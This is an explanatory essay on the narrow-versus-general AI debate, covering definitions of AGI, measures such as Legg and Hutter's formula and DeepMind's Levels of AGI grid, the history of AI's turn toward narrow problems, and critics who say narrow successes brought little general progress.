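# Will artificial general intelligence replace narrow AI? The debate, and the claim that narrow systems have made little progress

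## What separates narrow AI from general AI, and what would "replace" mean?

Narrow AI is AI for one task or limited domain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most or all mental tasks. Until a few years ago, every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow. Then companies released large language models, programs that write, translate, code and answer questions on almost any subject. This revived the questions of whether general systems will replace narrow ones, and whether decades of narrow successes, at chess or at predicting the shapes of proteins, brought the field any nearer to general intelligence. Some researchers think they brought it hardly any nearer. They accept that chess programs got better at chess, but think this was little progress towards a machine that can do what people do.

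Stockfish and AlphaFold are examples of narrow AI. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats every human player but can only play chess. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a general-purpose large language model that can draft a contract, explain a joke, and attempt chess and biology tasks. Whether any such model amounts to AGI is disputed.

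Narrow and general AI differ in how well they adapt when the task changes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel comes close to defining narrow systems as those that typically need a human to reprogram them when the context or specification changes slightly.

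### Pre-training, fine-tuning and benchmarks

A large language model gets most of its breadth from pre-training. Developers have a neural network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous and varied body of writing, and adjust its internal numbers after each error. Knowing grammar, facts and programming improves the predictions, so the network learns a good deal of each.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples from one task or field, such as radiology reports. The result can be quite narrow even though the original model was general. Such a model belongs with specialised systems like Stockfish, which is one reason the line between narrow and general AI is less clear than the names suggest.

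A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, credits benchmarks with driving much of the field's progress, because they are easy to rerun and test every system on the same tasks. But on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, the winning models often fit the contest so closely that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

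### Where the terms came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off a new arms race, since a country with fully automated military production would gain by striking early. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, quote his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind.

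Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term in 2001 without knowing of that paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote. He suggested it to Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, who needed a title for a book. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he didn't love the suggestion but liked the alternatives less. The book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), defines the term as requiring some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when it was built. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil had used "narrow AI" for programs that show one sort of intelligent behaviour in one sort of setting, and the term came to be used as the opposite of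 AGI.

People often use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI and "strong AI" to mean general AI, which confuses two distinctions. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a tool for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Because AGI is defined by abilities, a machine that could do every job a person can do but understood nothing would be AGI without being strong AI in Searle's sense. Morris and colleagues set his notion aside because nobody agrees on how to tell whether a machine is conscious.

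### Two ways of being general

No sharp line divides narrow AI from general AI. Goertzel argues that unlimited generality is probably impossible for anything with finite resources, and that humans, though more general than existing programs or other animals, are unlikely to be as general as anything could be. Some researchers go further and call human intelligence specialised. So generality comes in degrees, along two axes.

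One difference between narrow and general AI is the range of tasks a system can perform. AlphaFold performs one task, a model for medical questions covers a field, and ChatGPT covers a large part of what people do in writing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades the generality of AI agents on five levels, based on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how much those tasks differ.

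The other axis is whether a system must already be able to do a task or may learn it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who can do very little but learns very fast, is as intelligent as an adult. They treat the disagreement as one about time. A system that can do a hard task immediately may simply have had the right experience, and one that solves it only after trying every possible answer need not be clever. That leaves the ability to learn quickly as the sign of intelligence.

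Well-known definitions of AGI differ on whether a system must be able to learn. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and does not mention learning. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition requires a system that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human. Definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including one that requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills, which most writers would call superintelligence.

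Chollet combines the two axes into a single scale of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those a system has met before. A program that plays noughts and crosses by listing every position has none, since no position is new to it. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs has "local" generalisation, because it handles new examples of a familiar task. A household robot would need "broad" generalisation to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. "Extreme" generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet could name only living things as examples.

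### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter boiled some seventy published definitions of intelligence down to one sentence, in which it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics. Picture an agent, meaning anything that acts, in an environment that answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, with a reward for winning. Guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads is another. The agent's universal intelligence is

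$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score, and $\mu$ is an environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour (including any chance element) follows computable probabilities and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in $E$, each multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

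The weight halves with each extra bit of description. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights can't all be equal because the set of environments is infinite. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to capture Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

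Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Its expected reward at chess is high, but chess has little weight in the measure because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation. Nine times in ten the learner picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. Stockfish is far stronger at chess than Deep Blue but would do no better on this measure.

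Nobody can use the formula as it stands, because no procedure computes $K$ exactly; one can only approximate it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. The choice of weights matters because different weights could rank the same agents in a different order.

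### Intelligence as efficient learning

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same score to two agents that behave alike, even if one was built with ready-made answers and the other had to work them out. Chollet sees this as the central problem with judging intelligence by skill. He argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and that the result shows little about how the system would handle a different task.

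Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill over a stated range of tasks, allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that weren't announced in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

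This explains why chess misled people. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn other things. Playing chess well is therefore decent evidence of general intelligence in a person. A chess program gets its strength in a different way, and that strength is mostly evidence of its builders' intelligence.

Chollet applies the definition in his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only the knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that infants seem to start with. *Continual-ARC* (2026) extends ARC to a long stream of tasks. It then freezes the system and measures memorisation on fresh instances of tasks from the stream, and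 generalisation on 100 tasks that never appeared in it.

Chollet's "general" covers much less than Legg and Hutter's, which includes every computable environment. He limits it to the range of tasks within human experience and considers anything wider an unreasonable goal for AI.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on a grid rather than with a single number. The rows are levels of performance, and the columns are narrow and general. From level 2 upwards, the levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. The grid's entries date from September 2023.

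| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | Online crowd work such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or a little better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
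| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

On this grid, Stockfish and AlphaFold are four rows above the ChatGPT of 2023 and in a different column, so which is "more advanced" depends on the axis. A general system's level is the minimum it reaches over most tasks, so it can do much better than its rating on some of them. Morris and colleagues thought that the chatbots of the time wrote short essays and simple code at a competent level but were still weak at mathematics. Those ratings are three years old and may not describe the models of late 2026. The "Competent" row best fits most existing definitions of AGI.

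Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks make up the grid's general column or what share of them a system must pass, though they guess the share will be very high but below 100%. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a separate objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that using two columns makes generality a yes-or-no matter.

Burnell and colleagues, also from Google DeepMind, have since proposed a way to fill part of the gap. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Testers would give a system unpublished tasks for each faculty and compare its results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. This would produce a profile, so a system could score at the 99th percentile in reasoning and below the median in learning. The proposal is still a plan, and Burnell and colleagues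 think existing benchmarks are not good enough to carry it out, with large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

### Do current models already qualify?

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that the best large language models are already AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made the same claim about the models of 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, arguing that generality is what counts and that those models had it. Morris and colleagues objected that breadth without reliable performance is not enough. Chen and colleagues require both breadth and depth.

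They start with a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and drop requirements that no individual human meets. As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego summarises the argument, general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like architecture or superhuman ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier, named after Alan Turing's proposal to see whether a machine can pass for a person in a text conversation, covers ordinary literacy and conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. They say that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, clear the first two tiers, and that few people would clear the third. They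 want to judge machines by the standard we apply to other people, whom we credit with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.

When the philosophy news site Daily Nous reported the piece in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, readers criticised it. Tim Maudlin revived an old counterexample, a look-up table big enough to store an answer for every possible input. It could pass any test conducted through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Behaviour alone therefore cannot settle whether a system is intelligent, and how it arrived at its answers is also relevant evidence. Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, similarly insists on settling what intelligence *is* before asking how to detect it. These are good objections to the claim that the models have minds like ours, but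 they matter less to the question of replacement. A table that really did answer everything would replace a great many specialised programs, whether or not it was intelligent.

Will Conner pressed the point about agency. A generally intelligent system must plausibly form new goals in new situations and pursue them, and the *Nature* paper concedes that current models do not form independent goals. It replies that the Oracle of Delphi, which only answers when asked, would still count as intelligent. Conner found that reply much too quick. Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency. The paper defines AGI by what humans can do, then calls it anthropocentric bias when a critic counts tasks that involve movement. Morris and colleagues avoid this inconsistency by leaving physical tasks out of their definition.

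The objection most relevant to the distinction between narrow and general AI is that children learn concepts from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of text. The *Nature* authors answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true, but it answers the objection only if intelligence is skill. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning new skills, so on his definition the nine extra years are what should be counted. Much of the disagreement is about whether to measure skill or the efficiency of learning, and more test scores of the usual kind will not resolve it. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) also criticizes the question itself, noting that the *Nature* authors treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing.

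### Three meanings of "replace"

Even if today's models don't count as general AI, they or their successors might replace narrow systems. People who argue about this often mean different things by "replace."

A general system might replace a narrow one in performance, by doing the task better. A general-purpose model would have to beat Stockfish at chess, or predict protein shapes more accurately than AlphaFold. The comparison depends on whether tools count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test a system with whatever software its makers built in, though they admit the awkward result that a person would seem to become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. By that rule, a language model that passes the position to Stockfish and repeats its move plays chess as well as Stockfish does, but it would be odd to say that the model had overtaken Stockfish.

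Replacement in use, by contrast, means that people give the job to the general system and stop running the narrow one. This also depends on price, speed, reliability, law and habit, so it can happen with or without better performance. A firm might drop a good translation program for a chatbot that translates slightly worse because it already pays for the chatbot. A chess website that has to evaluate millions of positions a day might keep Stockfish even if a much larger, slower model played better. Morris and colleagues separate ability from use by insisting that AGI is about what a system could do, since legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability may hold back its deployment.

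In the broadest sense, "replace" would mean that narrow AI ends as a research programme and nobody sets out to build a system for a single domain. That could happen even if old narrow programs stayed in use for decades. It might not happen even if general models won every direct comparison, because they might still need to call on fast, cheap specialised software. And if a general model designed and trained AlphaFold's successor, the research programme would continue with few or no people working in it.

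## Why did AI research turn from general machines to narrow problems?

AI research began with the goal of building general machines. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon named the field in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which requested funding for ten people to work at Dartmouth College for two months. They assumed that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve problems that only people could then solve, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these in one summer.

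McCarthy recalls in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that he chose the name to "nail the flag to the mast". But the summer produced little. The Rockefeller Foundation gave only half the money he had asked for, most guests came for short stays, and there was no real joint work. Only two groups had results from working programs. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that learned to play draughts, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in propositional logic.

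### The General Problem Solver

Every method in the Logic Theorist was specific to logic. In 1957 its makers started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they hoped would solve many kinds of problem with the same few methods and also explain how people solve them. Many of their students instead wrote programs like the Logic Theorist, each for a single subject.

Laird and Rosenbloom, in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), describe how it worked. A programmer first set out the problem as a collection of possible states and "operators", the actions that lead from one state to another. GPS then followed a procedure called means-ends analysis:

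1. Compare the current state with the goal and find the differences.
2. Choose the operator that best reduces the most important difference.
3. Apply the operator if possible. Otherwise, treat whatever prevents it as a new problem and go back to step 1.

Laird and Rosenbloom's example is a trip from Pittsburgh to an office in California. The most important difference is the distance of more than 2,000 miles, so the procedure chooses a flight. The traveller can't board without getting to the airport and buying a ticket, so these become new problems to solve. The procedure isn't specific to travel, so given other states and operators, the same program could work on logic or on puzzles like DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit.

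GPS relied on the programmer to decide what was relevant. For a journey, the programmer had to include tickets and leave out the thousands of things that are irrelevant. Choosing what to include is often the hardest part of solving a problem. The letter puzzle has ten letters, so there are about 3.6 million ways to assign the digits. It becomes much easier if the solver also keeps track of the carries between columns and of which letters must be odd or even, but GPS could not find this approach itself. It could also keep going further into a subproblem without regard to the wider plan. When Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud, their subjects switched between rough plans and fine detail more flexibly than any version of GPS did.

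Larger problems brought another difficulty, the combinatorial explosion. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a thousand sequences of three steps and ten billion sequences of ten. The number of sequences is manageable in a small formal puzzle but not in most real problems. Programs usually deal with this by using knowledge of the subject to ignore nearly all the options, but knowledge of one subject is seldom much use in another.

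Work on a general problem solver produced a technique that helped make narrow programs successful. Newell and Simon noticed that people solving the letter puzzles often used small pieces of knowledge of the form "if this is the situation, do that", and they began to write programs as collections of such rules. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Feigenbaum heard Newell lecture on the idea at Stanford in 1967 and used it in DENDRAL, a program that infers the structure of a chemical from mass-spectrometer readings. The "expert systems" of the 1980s descended from DENDRAL.

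### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council helped pay for an AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI was not delivering the results researchers had promised. It asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to survey AI research. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and the council published his assessment in the *Lighthill Report* (1973), along with comments from the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and three others.

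Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between the two that included robots and general problem-solving programs. He thought the first two had some respectable achievements, though fewer than people had hoped for, and that the bridge was failing. Programs worked when programmers put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the subject, as with DENDRAL, while general methods failed because of the combinatorial explosion. Even chess programs, which played at the standard of an English county club player, owed their modest success to the human skill that went into the formula for scoring positions, with the computer contributing speed and reliability. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever", and he expected AI to break up over the next 25 years as each part joined the field in which it was useful.

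Lighthill's forecast was good about general AI but poor about narrow AI. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought highly general learning systems were unrealistic in the 20th century, and none appeared. But he thought machine recognition of handwriting was completely out of reach, and by the 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess 25 years after Lighthill wrote.

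Sutherland objected that the "bridge" was basic research, and doubted that the other two kinds of work could flourish without it. McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, complained that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving independently of its applications and of how brains work. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) questions the survey's independence, arguing that the council steered Lighthill in advance and that he had long believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

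The report caused a severe loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. I doubt the report deserves all the blame, though, because the council was already disappointed when it commissioned it, and Lighthill said most of the researchers he consulted were too.

### Military money and expert systems

IBM lost interest in AI around 1960, and from the 1960s to the 1990s most American support for the field came from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (at times called ARPA). At first the agency asked for little in return. Project MAC at MIT, for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives (National Research Council, *Funding a Revolution*, 1999). J.C.R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, justified such spending by arguing that AI would be essential to military command and control,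 but he let researchers choose their own problems.

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research to be relevant to military needs. Nils Nilsson, a Stanford AI researcher, recounts in *Understanding Queries and Signals* (2013) that DARPA's managers softened the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by describing their programmes in terms of applications. After that, the descriptions matched the work more closely. The National Research Council describes a radical change over the decades, from fundamental research at a few universities to applied work tied to military uses. One programme that suffered was the Stanford Research Institute's work on the robot Shakey, which was heavily criticised when its funder's expectations changed, even though it had led to lasting advances in planning and machine vision.

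Expert systems fitted the new conditions well. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to new cases. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe wrote at Stanford in the early 1970s, used about 600 rules to diagnose bacterial infections and, according to Defense Media Network, was 69 percent accurate on a set of test cases. The commercial success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built to configure customers' computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Laird and Rosenbloom write that he built it partly because Feigenbaum's group at Stanford had teased Carnegie Mellon for never trying its rule-based programs on a real task. By 1986 R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year.

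No general system could offer a company anything like that. Nilsson's *Boomtimes* (2013) describes how the promise of applications kept overall funding up through the 1970s despite the Lighthill report and the Mansfield Amendment. Enthusiasm for expert systems peaked in the mid-1980s.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers. These would run many logical inferences in parallel, and the planners hoped they would eventually converse and translate. The project was closer to the ambitions of 1955 than anything American companies were buying.

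Other governments saw it as an industrial threat. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, which ran from 1983 to 1990 and was worth £350 million, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018). Alvey brought large-scale AI funding back to Britain after the Lighthill years, but under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". In the United States, DARPA built its Strategic Computing programme around applications such as a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing battles. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted projects that politicians could understand, and used them to steer the agency's computing research.

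The Japanese project produced working parallel machines but not the general abilities its planners had hoped for. Meanwhile, cheaper conventional computers had become fast enough to compete with its special hardware. The turn to narrow problems was well under way by 1982, so the project's failure can't have started it, but the failure did give later funders another expensive example of general ambitions that failed.

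### Benchmarks and subfields

The market for expert systems shrank in the late 1980s because the rules were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their authors had not foreseen. Most researchers then turned to statistics and shared tests rather than returning to general intelligence.

From the mid-1980s, DARPA gave competing speech recognition teams the same recordings and had a government laboratory count the words each system got wrong. A funder could see every year whether the work it paid for was making progress, and a team with a better method could prove it. Many of the methods came from statisticians and electrical engineers who, the National Research Council notes, often did not think of themselves as AI researchers. Other subfields later adopted the same arrangement. The best-known example is ImageNet, a contest begun in 2010 in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand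 categories.

Judging research by test scores was good for science in many ways, but it favoured work that improved the scores. A student who cut the error rate on speech by a tenth had a publishable result, while one who made a program slightly more general had nothing comparable to report, because no accepted test measured generality. The field could therefore drift away from general intelligence even if researchers still believed in it.

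The amount of research also pushed AI toward narrow problems. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls that nobody could keep up with all of AI, so groups with a common set of problems broke away and founded their own journals and conferences, where the reviewers understood the work. He counts at least twenty or thirty of these groups. Computer vision alone eventually had at least four major conferences a year. Brooks insists that the people in these groups were all ultimately interested in general intelligence, however narrow their results looked. He may be right, but their papers and grants depended on the narrow results.

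### Was the turn a mistake?

In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig treat the change largely as a sign of maturity. AI researchers had started to build on existing theories, to support their claims with theorems or careful experiments, and to work on real applications instead of toy examples. They had also begun to draw on statistics and control theory, which the field's founders had tended to ignore. Because the field now published its error rates, it was much harder to accuse it of inflated predictions, as Lighthill had.

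Others worried that the separate pieces would never add up to a mind. Newell made an early version of this argument in his 1973 paper *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*. He was writing about psychology, where researchers ran many experiments on small questions about the mind. Newell thought they already had enough data to determine much of the mind's structure and should build theories that covered many phenomena at once. He spent his last decade on such a theory and on Soar, a program meant to embody it. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) presents this work as an effort to overcome the limitations that had kept GPS and related programs from becoming a general theory of the mind.

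Ronald Brachman applied a similar worry to AI in his 2005 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, *(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts*. The subfields had done well separately, but he did not expect an intelligent system to emerge unless people worked on combining them. Pei Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, updated in 2026) cites Newell for designing the overall architecture first and the modules afterwards, and Brachman for developing the separate abilities first and then connecting them. Brachman's approach leaves an important place for narrow research, but parts built on different theories may not fit together.

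These warnings concern integration, and one can accept them without accepting the stronger claim that narrow successes brought no general progress at all.

### The researchers who kept the general goal

Between about 2004 and 2007, calls for general-purpose systems reappeared both inside and outside mainstream AI. Wang, who took part, traces the AGI research community to a book edited by Goertzel and Pennachin and a 2006 workshop with about 40 participants. The researchers agreed on studying intelligence as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to build it. Many of them saw AGI as the original AI, with a "G" added because people working on specific problems had taken over the old name. Mainstream AI researchers showed little interest, so the AGI researchers started their own annual conference in 2008 and a journal in 2009, and set up a society.

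Adams, Arel and colleagues complain in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) that AI researchers had "largely settled" for narrow systems. Their example is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. To use it for insurance or a call centre, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to operating on a person's brain before each new kind of task.

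But when the AGI community tried to draw up a road map at a workshop in Tennessee in 2009, its members found that they didn't agree on where to start or what to aim for. There were nearly as many designs as researchers. The participants eventually settled on using the development of a human child as a guide, with tests of increasing difficulty as milestones.

Brooks was scathing about the results. In 2018 he counted 47 papers in the AGI journal over about ten years and found none that described a system showing intelligence in any meaningful way. He was annoyed that journalists treated this small group as the first serious push towards human-level AI when thousands of researchers had been working on it for 62 years. His criticism seems fair as a description of what the group had built, but it does not show that mainstream researchers were any closer to a general system, and Brooks did not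 think they were.

### How AGI became a mainstream goal

Companies revived interest in the general goal. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when many academics still found the phrase embarrassing. Google bought the firm in 2014. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. AlphaGo was a narrow system, but its victory greatly improved the reputation of a company that said it was working towards a general one. OpenAI, announced in December 2015, made AGI its official mission. The term became common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

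Large language models came partly from work on a narrow problem, speech recognition, and not from the AGI conferences. Beginning in the 1970s, speech-recognition researchers used programs that predict the next word to help a machine choose between phrases that sound alike. The laboratories that later built large language models measured their progress with benchmarks.

Wang has mixed feelings about this success. He includes ChatGPT in his list of representative AGI projects, along with Soar and his own system, NARS, but leaves out AlphaGo and Watson because they were not clearly aimed at AGI. Yet he is bothered that many people now treat "AGI" and "large language model" as synonyms and have never heard of the alternatives. He thinks the confusion comes from taking "general" to mean able to solve every problem that humans can solve. Under that definition, a language model that keeps adding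 human skills looks like the obvious route to AGI. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel had instead proposed that an AGI should have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience".

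## Why do some researchers say narrow AI has made little progress?

Some researchers say narrow AI has made little progress because they do not count success at separate tasks, such as chess, speech recognition and medical diagnosis, as progress towards general intelligence.

In *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel argue that a growing body of results about narrow problems "has not led to any kind of clear progress" towards the field's original goal of general-purpose systems. They add that nobody should lightly dismiss the practical achievements of applied AI or the improvements in specialised algorithms. They also say most AI researchers think early general projects, such as the General Problem Solver and Japan's Fifth Generation project, made no dramatic progress either.

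### Minsky's complaint

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, told an audience at Boston University that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," according to The Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He accused researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous thinking machine. He thought the worst fad was small robots, because graduate students spent three years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

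Minsky had explained his reasons a few years earlier in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (2000). The usual way to write a program, he said, is to find the best way to represent the problem, the best way to represent the knowledge it requires, and the best procedure for solving it. But each choice fits the program more tightly to one problem, and if the chosen method fails, the program has no alternative. Decades of programming this way had produced "millions of specialized, expert programs", each able to do only its own job. A child, by contrast, knows dozens of things about string, including that you can pull something with it but not push, that you shouldn't eat it, and that if you steal it the owner will be annoyed. Minsky thought people cope with new situations because they have several ways of thinking about each thing and can switch between them.

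Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* gives Minsky's example of a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved school algebra problems about people's ages by turning them into equations. Most high-school students find such problems hard. But the program could not handle sentences with other kinds of meaning, and attempts to extend it failed because it knew too little about how people use ordinary language. Minsky said that by 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs, but none could do what a typical five-year-old can.

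Some of his colleagues at MIT agreed. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* reports that Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory from 1972 to 1997, said "what went wrong went wrong in the '80s". Minsky blamed "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to a few simple formulas. In Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)*, he complained that researchers kept defining "smaller and smaller subspecialties" and were not open to doing things differently.

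Minsky was partly responsible for this himself, though. In 1968 he defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A chess program meets that definition. Chollet thinks that judging machines this way, task by task, helped produce a field that was very good at getting machines to do tasks but gave them little intelligence.

The blog post *AI is not brain dead, but perhaps it's mentally handicapped* (2005) partly agrees with Minsky. It argues that calling the research brain-dead is unfair, since it took many years of work before a credit card company's computer could understand a customer's voice on the phone. It also faults Minsky for focusing on high-level reasoning and neglecting perception and movement.

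Russell and Norvig's defence of the field's new rigour does answer the charge that AI is brain-dead, because it shows that the field now tests its claims properly. Wang and Goertzel reply that this rigour may have led to far fewer new ideas. Rigour also doesn't answer the more serious complaint, that narrow AI isn't making progress towards general intelligence, because careful experiments on speech recognition can't show whether improving it leads to general intelligence.

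### Who solved the problem?

Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, argue that narrow AI depends on "external" intelligence, meaning the programmer's. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. When a narrow program does something difficult, its designers have worked out how to do it, and the program carries out their solution.
2. A generally intelligent machine would have to work out solutions itself, including solutions to problems its designers never thought about.
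3. Therefore, the success of a narrow program is not progress towards a generally intelligent machine.

Voss and his co-author think that even people who set out to build AGI end up building narrow AI, and call this the "Narrow AI Trap". A team needs results soon, and the quickest way to raise a benchmark score is for an engineer to study the benchmark and build in whatever it requires. The score goes up, but the system is no better at solving problems by itself. A team that avoids this would look like it was failing, because an early general system would do very badly on existing benchmarks. Voss has an interest here, since his company, Aigo.ai, is developing an alternative, but the incentive he describes is real enough.

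The first premise is true of expert systems like MYCIN but less convincing for programs that learn. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, started with only the rules of chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi and improved by playing against itself. Nobody at DeepMind could have given it the solution, because nobody there played that well. Voss and Jovanović could answer that people still chose the game and set up the training, and that the finished program can't learn a new game until people set up training for it. That is true, but it is a weaker claim than saying the designers solved the problem.

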